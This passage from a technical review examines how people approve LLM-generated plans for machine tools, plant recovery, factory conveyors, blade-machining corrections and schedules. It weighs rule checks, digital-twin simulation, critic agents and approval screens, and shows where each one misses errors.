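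Park and colleagues also suggest replacing the actor with an augmented reality display that shows the steps to a person. If that person presses the buttons, they can decline any step by not pressing its button, and the model's trouble with coordinates no longer matters. However, they could also follow the display without thinking.

### A step record for a lathe

Each step in Park and colleagues' list is a record with five fields: a description of the instruction, a condition that must hold first, a single action, a target on the screen, and an expected outcome.

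Suppose an agent has planned a reference position return on a lathe with on-screen axis buttons. The workpiece spins, the X axis moves the tool towards or away from the workpiece's centre line, and the Z axis moves the tool along that line. The plan sends X to its reference position first, then Z. The table gives an invented record for the X step.

| Field | Entry | What the approver can check | What remains hidden |
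|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Return the X axis to its reference position | It matches the manual | Why X goes before Z |
| Condition | Reference mode on, door closed, spindle stopped | The mode and spindle speed on the screen, and the door by looking | Whether anything is in the tool's path |
| Action | Click once | The step enters no value | How far and how fast the axis will travel |
| Target | Button "X+" | It is the right button for this axis | Whether the click will land on it |
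| Expected outcome | X reference lamp on | The lamp, afterwards | What the tool touched on the way |

The step could still damage the machine even if everything in the second column is correct. Sending X home first is normal practice because it takes the tool clear of the workpiece before the tool moves lengthways. But if the alarm interrupted a boring operation, the tool is inside a hole in the workpiece, and moving X outwards drives it into the wall of the hole. In that case, Z has to move first so that the tool leaves the hole the way it went in.

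An experienced machinist would look through the machine's window before pressing a button. Someone approving the step from an office sees only the panel, and panels show only part of the machine's state, as *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (2025) notes. The record would be more useful with a sixth field stating what would make the step wrong, such as "Do not run if the tool is inside the workpiece". Even an approver who has never used a lathe would then know what to ask. An LLM could draft these sentences from the manual, but it would probably miss hazards that the manual leaves out.

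### Checking the whole plan by symbolic rollout

A program can check the condition fields of a whole plan before the first click, using a method called symbolic rollout. It keeps a list of facts about the equipment, such as "reference mode is on". It checks the first step's preconditions against the list, updates the list with that step's written effects, and moves on to the second step. Symbolic rollout doesn't model how a motor or a piece of metal behaves, as a physical simulation does.

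*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) defines the check for household robots. A plan is valid if every step's preconditions hold when that step begins. The software calculates the facts at that point by applying the written effects of all the earlier steps to the starting facts, so it can run the whole check before the robot moves.

On the lathe, *s*₀ might be "automatic mode on, door closed, spindle stopped". The first step selects reference mode, which changes only the mode. The second step requires reference mode, a closed door and a stopped spindle. All three hold, so it adds "X referenced" to the state. The third step requires "X referenced" and adds "Z referenced". If the LLM omits the first step, the rollout stops at the X step because reference mode is off.

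SAGE's check stops at the first violation and returns a reason from a fixed list, such as that the plan picks up an object before finding it. Unlike the stated reasons at Stuttgart, this reason is faithful, because it comes directly from the rule that blocked the step. It is useful mainly when a plan fails, because when a plan passes, the approver learns only that the check found no violation.

The check is about 250 lines of Python, makes no LLM calls and takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan. When Bui and colleagues added it to several planners in a household simulator, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose for all of them. The gain was largest, up to 11 percentage points, for a planner with no checks of its own. The simulator judged success independently of the check's rules, so the planners didn't improve merely by satisfying those rules.

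Software could apply the same check to a machine tool by first converting the manual into step records with fixed terms for modes and device states. Park and colleagues' records already include a condition and an expected outcome, which could serve as a step's precondition and effect.

Whether the remaining 2.7 per cent matters depends on what the software does with a plan that still fails. If it blocks the plan, the factory loses some time. If it sends the plan on after a fixed number of repairs, the check has only made violations rarer. The planning algorithm published by Bui and colleagues has this gap, because it checks a group of steps and has the LLM repair any violation, up to a set number of times, but doesn't check the last repair. Their separate gate closes the gap by checking actions just before execution. A factory system would also need such a gate immediately before the click.

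### What a passed check guarantees

If every command has to go through the gate and the gate has no faults, no step that breaks the written rules can run. This guarantee holds even if the approver is tired or the LLM has written nonsense. But it covers only the written rules and the state the software has on record.

The rules themselves can be wrong. In the lathe example, an engineer thinking of ordinary turning might write that Z may move only after X is home. If the tool is inside a hole, the rollout then passes a plan that moves X first and breaks the tool, and rejects the safe plan, which moves Z first. An approver who has learned to trust the check would be more likely to accept the damaging plan than one who had no check.

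*GARV* (2026) describes a method for checking high-level robot plans against written rules. Suppose a rule forbids a robot from entering area C, and the plan sends it from A to B. The plan doesn't mention C, but some routes from A to B may pass through it. GARV checks every route in its model with a monitor, a small state machine that enters a "bad" state as soon as a route breaks the rule. If no route reaches a bad state, the software issues a certificate. Otherwise it looks for a safe route with the same endpoints. If it can't find one, or can't make the robot take it, it returns a counterexample or the answer "unable to certify". That answer is useful to an approver because it shows that the software has reached the limit of what it can check.

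GARV's certificate is valid only under its contract, which is the written model and rules. The proof assumes that the model includes every route the robot can produce. If someone later removes a barrier and opens a new route, the certificate doesn't cover that route.

The recorded state can be wrong even when the rules are right, because symbolic rollout assumes that every step has its written effects. SAGE relies on this assumption even after a step has failed, working out the current state by replaying the written effects of the completed steps. This is quick, but the failure may mean that an earlier step didn't do what it should. If a clamp was reported closed but stayed open, the replay will still show it as closed.

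In *Hierarchical Planning for Complex Tasks with Knowledge Graph-RAG and Symbolic Verification* (2025), the software compares the state predicted by the rules with the state derived from the robot's camera, and treats any difference as a sign that a step went wrong. In *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), the planner marks uncertain assumptions and inserts a check, such as a sensor reading, before the steps that depend on them. On the lathe, the check could be a prompt for the operator to look and confirm that the tool is outside the workpiece. Answering a question about the machine is much harder to do without thinking than pressing "approve".

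Bui and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how many failures a rule check misses. SAGE's plans had 17 times fewer precondition failures than those of a planner that wrote its plan in one go, but the simulator still accepted only 71 per cent of their steps, against 60 per cent for the comparison planners. The rules presumably didn't cover most of the remaining failures. Expected outcomes can be wrong too. An automatic check of whether a plan had achieved its goal passed only 8 per cent of the reference plans, which were supposed to be correct, so Bui and colleagues didn't rely on it.

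### Who writes the rules, and who may change them

On a machine tool, many of these rules would come from manuals, which often leave out what every machinist knows. Some systems therefore revise their rules during use. In *Robot Operating Home Appliances by Reading User Manuals* (Zhang et al., 2025), a vision-language model, which reads both text and images, builds a symbolic model of an appliance from its manual and links each action to a control on the panel. The software then updates the symbolic model according to what the robot sees. This worked better than letting a vision-language model choose button presses directly. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) starts with written rules for a microwave panel, among other examples, and uses an LLM to generate and verify hypotheses about what the rules are missing.

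Pressing a button to learn what it does is acceptable on a microwave but could damage the spindle on a lathe, so a person should approve new rules before the software depends on them. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* describes this kind of approval for a modular production system. A formal planner looks for a plan that satisfies the written model of what the equipment can do. If there isn't one, LLM agents propose a change to the model, and the user decides whether to accept it. In tests, three of four impossible requests led to a concrete proposal, and all five scenarios that required adaptation ended in a workable plan after user-approved changes.

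Approving a rule change is a bigger decision than approving a plan, because the rule will affect every later plan that uses it. The user also has a reason to approve the change quickly, since they want the machine to run and the software has found no permitted way to run it. Sometimes the rule is out of date, but sometimes it exists because of an accident the user has never heard of. If each rule listed its source, such as a manual page or an engineer's name, the user could find out why it exists before changing it.

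### How much to put in one step

Park and colleagues allow one operation per step, such as a click or a text entry. This gives the actor the exact instructions it needs but is less useful to an approver. Someone approving the A250625 procedure click by click would see "Program Manager", "New", a name, a description and "OK". Each step is harmless, and none would prompt the approver to ask whether an empty program solves the problem.

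If the whole procedure is a single step, "Register a program", the approver can see its purpose but not its parameters. They can't see the program's name or notice that another program already uses it. On the lathe, the single step "Return all axes to reference" would hide the order in which the axes move. As with the robot's route from A to B, the endpoint is safe, but moving the axes in the wrong order could destroy the tool.

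Planners already group steps in ways that could reduce the number of approvals. SAGE divides a task into two to five sub-goals, then expands each into steps and keeps the boundaries between sub-goals. *Hierarchical Planning for Complex Tasks* distinguishes macro actions from the atomic actions that make them up. An approval screen could show each sub-goal as a heading, with its steps and parameters underneath, and ask for one decision on the group. The approver would then make fewer decisions and still see the details needed to make them. Steps that move the machine would still need their own approval.

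Keeping the boundaries between sub-goals also helps when something fails. SAGE rewrites only the unfinished part of the failed sub-goal. In tests with deliberate failures, it recovered as reliably as planners that rewrote everything, with 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer LLM calls. A person would also have less to reread. The software should still ask the person to approve the new steps. It should also recheck the later sub-goals, because the person approved them on the assumption that the original steps would run.

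### When waiting is dangerous

Step approval pauses the machine before every step, and designers tend to assume that a paused machine is safe. That assumption is often reasonable for robot arms near people. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) defines an arm's safe state as a full stop, following the draft of the robot safety standard.

A delay between approvals can damage some equipment. Suppose one maintenance step starts a pump and the next opens its outlet valve. If the approver takes a phone call between them, the pump runs against a closed valve and overheats. Each step satisfies its preconditions, and a symbolic rollout finds no fault, because the rules cover the order of the steps but not the time between them. The designer could reorder the plan to open the valve first, if the plant allows it, or combine the two steps so that the approver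 accepts both before the pump starts.

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) describes a stricter principle for arm movements. The controller executes the next piece of a movement only if it has verified that piece as safe. Otherwise it follows a previously verified fallback path that ends in a stop. Similarly, before starting a step, approval software could check that the machine can safely stay in the resulting state for as long as an answer may take, or that it has a tested way to return to a state where it can. For the pump, the way back is to switch it off if no approval arrives within a few seconds.

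A person can also approve a step too early. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes a repair in which a rover opens a shutter at the press of a button, waits 180 seconds for an overheated unit to cool, and then resets the breaker. A person who approved the reset after ten seconds would be approving a correct step before the unit had cooled. The software has to enforce the wait as a precondition, so that an early approval takes effect only once the unit has cooled.

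Earlier in the same run, the rover lifted a failed battery module out of its bay at 175 seconds and lowered the spare into it at 745. The bay was empty or the work on it incomplete for almost ten minutes, and any pause for approval would have prolonged this. The overheating came at about 959 seconds. Earth had set at 925, so the people on the ground had presumably lost direct contact by then. The rover carried on because its rules allow it to take reversible actions without asking them.

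Factories could use the same distinction between reversible and irreversible steps to decide which ones need a person, and avoid many pointless clicks. But the label "reversible" is also a written rule, and whether it is correct can depend on the machine's state. Moving a lathe's X axis outwards, for example, is reversible when the tool is in open air but not when it is inside a hole.

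## Recovery plans and factory faults tested in simulation

A rule check can confirm that a pump is allowed to start, but predicting how fast the tank behind it will fill requires a simulation of how the equipment behaves over time. Researchers have connected LLM planners to such simulations mainly to handle faults, because a fault can leave a plant in a condition for which nobody has written a procedure. The LLM proposes a recovery plan, the simulation tests it, and a person could review the result before any machine moves.

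In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) of Imperial College London built a system that tests recovery plans in simulation. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, a study from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents run a simulated factory with hidden faults. Neither study tested human approvers. In the Imperial College design, a human operator is one possible fallback if the software finds no valid plan. One task in the Siemens study includes waiting for an operator to confirm a refill, but Köhle and colleagues report no participants.

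### The plan, simulate and revise loop

Vyas and Mercangöz divide the work among five agents. A monitoring agent detects when measurements leave their permitted range. An action agent, which is an LLM, proposes a recovery. A simulation agent tests the proposal on a model of the plant, and a validation agent checks the outcome. If the proposal fails, a reprompting agent uses the reason it failed to write a new prompt for the action agent. The loop repeats until a proposal passes or the software reaches its limit on attempts.

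The first test models the plant as a finite state machine, which lists the states the equipment can be in and the moves allowed between them. The table shows an invented example for a mixing tank.

| State | Allowed next states |
|---|---|
| 0: stopped by a fault | 1 |
| 1: valves closed | 2 or 3 |
| 2: tank drained | 3 |
| 3: tank filled | 4 |
| 4: normal operation | 0 |

The LLM has to get the tank from state 0 to state 4. Suppose it proposes 0 → 3 → 4. The simulation agent looks up state 0, finds that only state 1 may follow, and stops. The validation agent reports that the move from 0 to 3 isn't allowed, and the reprompting agent adds this to the prompt. The LLM then proposes 0 → 1 → 3 → 4. Every move in this plan is allowed, so it passes.

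However, this plan skips the draining. The engineer allowed the move from state 1 to state 3 for an empty tank, but after a fault the tank may still hold half a batch, and filling it again could make it overflow. The state machine doesn't record the level, so the loop can't detect this risk. An approver who reads "valid path found" would need to know the tank to question the plan.

The simulation in this test only checks whether each move is on the list, much like a symbolic precondition check, and does not model any physics. The word "simulated" on an approval screen could mean such a check or a full calculation of flows and temperatures, and the approver should know which.

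### How often the loop found a valid path

Vyas and Mercangöz generated random state machines with 4 to 25 states and 4 to 300 transitions. They report 180 state machines in total, but their tables list 20 for each of ten sizes, or 200. The percentages below are averages over the ten sizes.

| Model | Valid at the first attempt | Valid within five revisions | Worst size, within five revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
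| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 53% | 61% | 30% |

Some of the figures for GPT-4o-mini are inconsistent. On the smallest machines it found a valid path at the first attempt in 75 per cent of cases and eventually in all of them, yet the table lists an average of zero revisions. Perhaps some columns leave out machines that others include, which might also explain the missing 20.

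Feedback greatly improved the results of the two OpenAI models but did little for Llama, which often proposed a path that the software had already rejected. These are old models, and a current one would very probably do better. The test shows whether an LLM can find a valid path and correct its mistakes, but not that a factory should use one for this job, because a conventional search algorithm would find the shortest path through any of these machines every time, in a fraction of a second.

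If no path passes within five revisions, the software in this test keeps the last one. The general design instead hands control to a cautious fallback policy or a human operator. An approval system should follow the general design, because otherwise the approver may receive a plan that has already failed the software's check, without any warning that it failed.

### Two heaters, real and simulated

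In the second test, the LLM sets the power of two small laboratory heaters to hold their average temperature at a target while a fan blows on one of them. Vyas and Mercangöz compared it with a PID controller, the standard feedback controller in industry, on both the real heaters and a digital twin. A PID controller corrects according to the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. The table gives the average temperature error in degrees.

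| Controller | Real heaters | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |

The LLM's error was 35 per cent larger than that of PID control on the real heaters and nearly three times as large on the twin, though Vyas and Mercangöz call their performance similar. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-3.5 on the twin, with an error of 0.82.

The difference between the columns matters more to an approver. The same PID controller made errors 3.6 times as large on the real heaters as on the twin. The team had built the twin because varying starting temperatures and room conditions made results from the real heaters hard to repeat. The twin left out that variation, which made the experiment easier to repeat but also made both controllers look better. Someone who approved the PID controller after watching it on the twin would have expected an error of about 0.2 degrees.

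The twin also paused while the LLM worked, but the real heaters kept warming under the previous command, so the LLM's readings went out of date. This led to more revisions, and decisions took an average of 34 seconds on the real heaters, compared with 12 on the twin. Waiting for a person to approve each setting would make the readings even more outdated.

Vyas and Mercangöz also compared the LLM's own temperature predictions with a proper calculation. The LLM predicted a rise of 3.7 degrees between the third and the thirtieth second, but the correct figure was 0.5. In one example, it ignored the heat the heaters lose to the room. An approver who reads "the temperature will reach 309 K" should therefore check whether the number came from a simulation or from the LLM.

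### Recovery from known faults

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) later applied the loop to fuller models, simulating a four-tank mixing plant and a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. GPT-4.1-mini recovered the mixing plant in all 50 runs with a fault and the reactor in 28 of 30. GPT-4o-mini recovered them in 41 of 50 and 23 of 30. The hardest fault for GPT-4o-mini was a cooling valve stuck nearly closed, for which it found an acceptable plan in only 4 of 10 runs. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 10, typically after about two revisions.

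The LLMs had a considerable advantage in these runs because the monitoring software identified the fault for them. The simulation also had this information. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a digital twin can test a plan only against faults that someone has already modelled. If the reactor's valve is stuck but is modelled as opening normally, a plan to increase the cooling will pass the test.

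### What a perfect copy of the plant can do

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tests how much a digital twin helps in a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. Before an action goes ahead, the twin projects its consequences over 30 minutes. The twin is an exact copy of the simulated plant, including any active fault, so the test excludes any mismatch between model and plant.

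In one of the 20 fault scenarios, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column sprang a leak. Without a check, GPT-5 nano lowered the target level for the drum. The level controller then drew liquid off faster, and the plant shut down 13 minutes after the leak began. With no agent at all, it shut down after 36 minutes. With the twin as a check, the software chose a plan that reduced the plant's throughput and the flow out of the drum, so the drum kept enough liquid until the leak ended.

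The next table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant shutdown. With no agent, 18 did. The rule checks cover things like the agent's authority, its evidence and the required procedure, but don't predict what the plant will do.

| Model | No check | Second LLM as judge | Digital twin | Rule checks | Rule checks and projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
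| GPT-5 nano, decisions on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The digital twin helped GPT-5 nano when the agent kept intervening, since each intervention was another chance to do harm. It made almost no difference in the other four rows. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each scenario only once per set-up, so differences of one or two shutdowns may be due to chance. The set-ups also differed in how they planned and handled rejected proposals, so the table compares whole systems.

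Even with a perfect model, 5 to 12 shutdowns still occurred, partly because some faults had no good remedy. In four scenarios the condenser lost most of its cooling, and a separate analysis found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. The twin can also recommend an action that doesn't restore normal operation if it projects a better outcome than doing nothing. An approval screen should therefore show whether a plan would restore production or only delay the shutdown, for example by ten minutes. If the plan would only delay it, the operator may decide to shut the plant down in an orderly way instead.

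The benchmark paused the simulated plant during each decision. With GPT-5 nano, a decision took about two minutes with a check on the twin and 8 seconds without one. When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed and nobody acted, the plant shut down about seven minutes later. In a separate test, the software took two minutes to confirm that fault. On a real plant with these timings, the operator would have about three minutes to read the plan, watch the projection and decide.

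### Six modules around a conveyor

The Siemens and Munich study used a simulation instead of a real factory. Köhle and colleagues modelled it on a laboratory line with six modules around a hexagonal conveyor. One module supplies empty plates, two place wooden blocks on them, and the others inspect, recycle and deliver the product. Each simulated module offers its functions as OPC UA methods, as the real one would, so real hardware could later replace the simulation without changes to the agents.

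Before each LLM call, a filter called the tool availability manager works out which commands are physically possible in the current state and hides the rest from the agents. For example, the inspection command appears only once a plate is inside the inspection module. This would save an approver from reading impossible proposals, but the agents could still propose a possible command that is wrong.

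Köhle and colleagues compared three designs. In the orchestrator design, a central agent runs the conveyor and gives tasks to an agent at each module. In the peer-to-peer design, the module agents pass plates and messages to one another. In the monolithic design, a single agent controls everything. All three used Gemma4:31B, an open-weight model, and attempted each of nine challenges ten times. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten.

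| Challenge | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Monolithic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5: single orders, including a refill and a faulty product | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each |
| 6: two orders at once | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 7: all blocks in one assembly module defective | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 8: assembly module signals success but places no blocks | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 9: conveyor signals success but the plate stays put | 10 | 5 | 4 |
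| Mean solve rate | 87% | 93% | 93% |

Every design solved the five ordinary challenges every time, which raises the mean success rates. On challenges 7 to 9, the peer-to-peer and monolithic designs averaged 80 per cent and the orchestrator 63 per cent. No design did well on all three. The orchestrator resolved the hidden conveyor fault in all ten runs but usually failed on another hidden fault, when one module held only defective blocks, because it kept sending plates back to that module.

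### A conveyor that signals success

The conveyor fault is a silent fault, in which a command returns "success" without having its physical effect. The agent orders the belt to carry a plate clockwise from edge 0 of the hexagon to edge 1. The belt's software confirms the move, but the plate stays at edge 0.

The command filter doesn't help here, because moving the plate is possible according to the information it has. The agent has to notice that the confirmation conflicts with the plate's recorded position, stop relying on the belt, and send the plate round the other way. The orchestrator did this in every run, and Köhle and colleagues attribute its success to its view of the whole transport network. An agent that already knew about the fault could have filled the order with 21 commands, but the orchestrator needed between 26 and 71. Under step approval, a person would have had to approve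 all of them, including repeated orders to a belt that wasn't moving. Someone standing beside the conveyor would probably have seen the problem after one or two of those orders.

The agents could detect the conflict because software kept a separate record of where the plates were and added it to every prompt. Without that record, the monolithic design solved the conveyor challenge in two runs instead of four. The simulation updates the record when its state changes, so a plate that hasn't moved stays at edge 0 in the record. A real factory has no simulation state to draw on. If its record relied on the belt's confirmations, it would place the plate at edge 1 and the agents would see no conflict. The factory would need a sensor at edge 1 that detects the plate directly.

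Suppose the same fault exists on the real line and an engineer has to approve a plan in advance. The plan sends a plate clockwise to edge 1, adds five blocks and delivers the product. In a simulation without the fault, the plate reaches edge 1 and the order finishes on time. The simulation runs the plan correctly but models a working belt, so the engineer has no reason to reject the plan, even though the real plate will not move.

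Köhle and colleagues propose something close to this arrangement as future work. The agents would write a production program and verify it in simulation instead of controlling the machines live, and a human engineer would review and approve the program before it reaches the hardware. The engineer could then inspect a complete program, which live control doesn't allow. But a fixed program can't reroute a plate when a belt fails silently, which is how the agents solved the conveyor challenge, unless someone has written that response into it. The factory could recover some of that ability by having the program check a sensor after each move and stop if the plate isn't there.

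### Errors that survive simulation

In an invented example, an LLM writes 100 plans, 10 of them bad. Simulation rejects 7 of the bad plans and none of the good ones. The approver then receives 93 plans, 3 of them bad, so the share of bad plans falls from 10% to about 3%.

The 3 remaining plans are bad for reasons that the model cannot show. One relies on a dead conveyor segment, another relies on a gripper that has worn smooth, and the third sends a robot arm through a space where someone has parked a trolley. In simulation, the conveyor runs, the gripper holds and the space is empty, so the approver sees each plan succeed no matter how many times they watch the replay.

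All three bad plans that the simulation missed also get past the viewer of the replay, because the replay contains no trace of their errors. A manager might expect fewer than one to get through, reasoning that simulation catches 70 per cent of bad plans and a careful viewer catches 70 per cent of the rest. That calculation assumes the viewer has a fresh chance of noticing each error. If the operator instead spent the same time at the machine and caught two of the three, only one bad plan would remain among 91.

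The 7 rejected plans may also be simulated again, because in a plan, simulate and revise loop the LLM changes them until they pass. Some changes will improve the plan, but a change that happens to exploit a mistake in the simulation model will pass just as easily. Allowing more revisions makes it more likely that a plan will pass that works only in simulation.

Watching the replay still helps with errors that the model can show but the automatic test doesn't check for. A test may check only throughput and collisions, while an operator notices that the robot carries a heavy part over a walkway. A second look at the replay could reveal this kind of error, but not the last three errors in the example.

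### A faithful simulation of the wrong request

A plan can be wrong even when the model is accurate, if the software misinterprets what the operator wants. In *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, Ko and Lin (2026) built a system in which an LLM turns a request into several candidate strategies, a simulation tests them, and the operator accepts, revises or cancels the recommended one. They tested it on four virtual lines where robots sort surgical instruments.

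In one case, the request was to give priority to instruments other than scissors, but the LLM translated this as first come, first served. The simulation ran that rule and showed no deviation from it. The system rejected the strategy because the line was too slow, so the error did no harm. If the line had been faster, the system would have accepted the strategy with no deviation recorded.

Such mistakes were common. All 12 outputs Ko and Lin checked for correct format passed, but 13 of the 27 cases they checked for meaning failed. The simulation can't correct these errors because it receives only the translated version. An approval screen could show the two versions side by side: "You asked for: non-scissors first. Simulated: first come, first served." An operator could spot the difference without knowing anything about the simulation. It is unknown whether operators would do so in practice,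 because the researchers played the operators themselves.

### Checking the model against the machine

In Ko and Lin's simulated tests, an average of 97.5 per cent of the checked placements were within 6 centimetres of their target. Both the instrument's position and the target come from the simulated scene, so the figure doesn't measure how accurately a real robot would place the instrument. Ko and Lin say that this would need comparison with physical equipment. Passing several checks could also provide no more evidence than passing one, since they warn that checks sharing a biased simulation may all accept the same error.

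Replaying a movement that a machine has already made can bring a simulation closer to the real machine. In *Recova* (2026), a system for helping robots recover from failures, a coding agent builds a digital twin of the robot's workstation. It adjusts the positions of objects and how they behave on contact until a recorded movement, replayed in the twin, lines up with the real camera views. This fits the twin to the workstation's actual layout, but a match on one movement is weaker evidence about a movement that reaches further or grips a heavier part. A stricter test would be to replay a second recording that the agent hadn't used for the adjustment, and show the approver how far the replay differs from the camera views.

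The same distinction applies to previews of robot motion. A preview on a screen shows the planned path among only the objects in the model, so it omits the parked trolley. An augmented reality preview overlays the path on the operator's view of the real workstation, so the operator should be able to see the virtual arm pass through the real trolley. It would still show a worn gripper holding the part, because the grip comes from the model. Operators might also trust a preview more because it appears in the real room. Vyas, Köhle, Ko and their colleagues didn't test what operators notice in either kind of preview.

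Engineers could also test a plan before approval by adding faults to the simulation, as Köhle and colleagues did to test their agents. The software would run the plan once for each conveyor segment, with that segment dead but still signalling success. For one segment, it might record that the plate never arrives and the assembly module places five blocks with no plate beneath them. The approver would then know that the plan fails if that segment is dead, and could check the segment before approving. The method covers only the faults that someone has thought to include, though a dead conveyor is an obvious one.

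## What a person signs off: machining corrections and production schedules

An operator facing a plant fault may have about three minutes to judge a recovery plan. An engineer who corrects a cutting program between parts, or a planner who releases the afternoon's schedule, usually has longer. That extra time lets designers give the approver evidence that software has already checked. But the factory keeps changing after approval, so a plan that was right when signed may be wrong when it runs.

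### Where a machining correction comes from

No milled part matches its drawing exactly. If the error repeats from part to part, an engineer can cancel much of it with a compensation, a small deliberate change to the tool path or the stored tool offsets. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes MAKA, a system of LLM agents that proposes compensations for titanium rotor blades. The team milled 16 blades and scanned each at 15 pairs of points, with one point of each pair on each side of the blade.

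At each pair, MAKA takes the measured error and subtracts the path error that a virtual copy of the machine predicts. It then fits a straight line to the remainder across the 16 blades. The predicted error for blade *n* is

*p* + *c* + *b*(*n* − 1)

where *p* is the path error, *c* is a constant error that includes bending of the blade, and *b* is the change from one blade to the next. A steady change suggests that the cutter is wearing. Large scatter around the line warns that the process is unstable and that a bold correction would be risky.

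Software converts the chosen correction into machine offsets. The cutter is tilted 25 degrees, so a correction Δ becomes a length offset of Δ cos 25° and a radius offset of Δ sin 25°. For one pair, MAKA proposed offsets of 0.002497 and 0.001164 inches, which correspond to a correction of about 0.07 millimetres. An approver can check that conversion with a calculator, but it is the least doubtful part of the proposal, since the size of Δ depends on the scans, the simulation and the fitted line.

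### Three working agents and a critic

A single LLM with access to all this data could skip a calculation and write a plausible number instead. MAKA divides the work among several agents to prevent that. A central agent interprets the request and routes tasks to the others. An analysis agent may report a calculated number only if a conventional software tool produced it, and must record which tool as the number's provenance. A knowledge-graph agent looks up machining facts among 2,701 short statements and must cite the ones it relies on. Another LLM extracted these statements from four papers on titanium.

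A critic agent then checks that the answer fits the request, that every number traces back to a tool and every cited limit to a statement, and that the proposal is physically plausible and within safety bounds, such as a maximum offset. It can accept the proposal, send it back for revision or escalate it to a person. If the revisions run out, it must escalate, whereas the software in Imperial College's state-machine test kept its last failed path.

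MAKA is a stronger check on explanations than the one-line reasons at Stuttgart because it withholds a recommendation until there is evidence for each number. A person reviews only the recommendations that pass this check, and does so before anyone enters them in the software that generates tool paths.

### What the tests measured

Hoang and colleagues gave six open-weight models 75 questions about the blade data. Each model answered them once within MAKA and once as a single LLM with the same tools. An answer passed if the model called the right tools in the right order with valid inputs. Both setups did well on questions that needed one tool. MAKA's lead reached 87.5 percentage points on questions that needed two, and was at least 32 points on longer ones. With 25 questions per level, each question is worth 4 points, so a lead of 87.5, which is not a multiple of 4, suggests that some questions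 were not counted.

To test the critic, the team removed about 30 per cent of the hints about which tools a question needed. They scored the choice of tools from 0 to 1, penalising both missing and unnecessary tools. The average score was 0.29 without the critic and 0.67 with it. The critic can evidently notice an incomplete calculation. But the team reports no test in which the calculation was complete and the answer dangerous, such as an offset ten times too large, so the critic's safety checks remain unmeasured.

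The knowledge graph raised the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 47 to 57 per cent. The questions came from the same papers as the graph, so the models still answered about four in ten wrongly even when they had the relevant material.

Finally, the team applied a series of compensations in a digital twin, and the predicted error fell from around 0.25 millimetres to within about 0.025 millimetres over most of the blade. They did not cut a blade with these compensations, so the 0.025 is only a prediction. The simulations matched the scans on where the error was largest, but the team did not aim to match its size at each point. None of the tests involved an approver.

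### What a person adds after the critic

A person who receives an accepted recommendation is more useful for supplying facts that the data don't contain than for tracing its numbers back to their sources. Tracing the numbers would mostly repeat the critic's work.

Suppose wear adds 0.0001 inches of error per blade, and someone installs a new cutter after the eighth blade. The error climbs from 0 to 0.0007 inches, drops back to 0, and climbs again. A straight line fitted to all 16 blades rises only a quarter as fast as the real wear and predicts an error of 0.00056 inches for blade 17. The real error would be 0.0008 inches with the current cutter and about zero with a fresh one. The errors would scatter widely around the line, so the critic might escalate the case, but only someone who knew about the new cutter could explain the scatter.

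A person can also judge whether a source applies. Two of the four titanium papers are about turning, in which the workpiece spins, but the blades are milled. In one published explanation of why the blade bends, MAKA lists first a cutting force that varies more than 1,500 times a second. The finishing cutter's six teeth strike the blade only about 370 times a second, even at 3,667 revolutions per minute, the faster of the two speeds the team compared. MAKA's claim has a source and would pass the provenance check, but it probably doesn't apply to this cut.

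In another example, a user asks for compensation "for parts 4 to 16". The reply describes its values as being for inspection *pairs* 4 to 16, and its table lists all 15 pairs. Perhaps the software used the right blades and only the wording is wrong. The approver would have to ask, because the provenance would be just as complete if the correction were based on the wrong blades.

Some decisions also depend on the factory's priorities. MAKA recommended a setting that bends the blade less, with a feed rate of 15.4 inches per minute instead of 22.8. At that rate, cutting the same path would take about 48 per cent longer. MAKA's list of considerations includes tool wear and cooling, but not this extra time. Ko and Lin leave this kind of judgement to the operator, who decides based on task objectives and local conditions even when a strategy has met every mandatory constraint. Their software intercepted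 seven of eight invalid inputs, so the operator also can't assume that it has stopped every bad request.

When MAKA's critic escalates, it reports which checks failed and what information it needs, so the person has a specific question to answer. When the critic accepts a recommendation, the person gets no such question, and a busy engineer may simply approve it. A designer could add one, such as "Has anyone changed the cutter since blade 1?" MAKA also lets a person override the critic and records who took responsibility, but the record would be more useful to the next engineer if it also had to include a reason.

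### APEX: schedules without a link to the machines

A production schedule sets which machine does each job and when. *APEX* (Grumbach and Görlitz, 2026) describes a scheduling system from the German company Qunevo. A planner asks for a change in ordinary language, and an LLM agent edits the factory model and starts a search. Conventional algorithms then build and check the schedule.

In the main test of the agent, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra handled eight requests, three times each, for an invented factory with six jobs and four machines. All 24 sessions passed an independent check of the saved models and schedules. The requests were precise, and the team knew them when it prepared the agent's guidance, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent would handle vague or conflicting requests.

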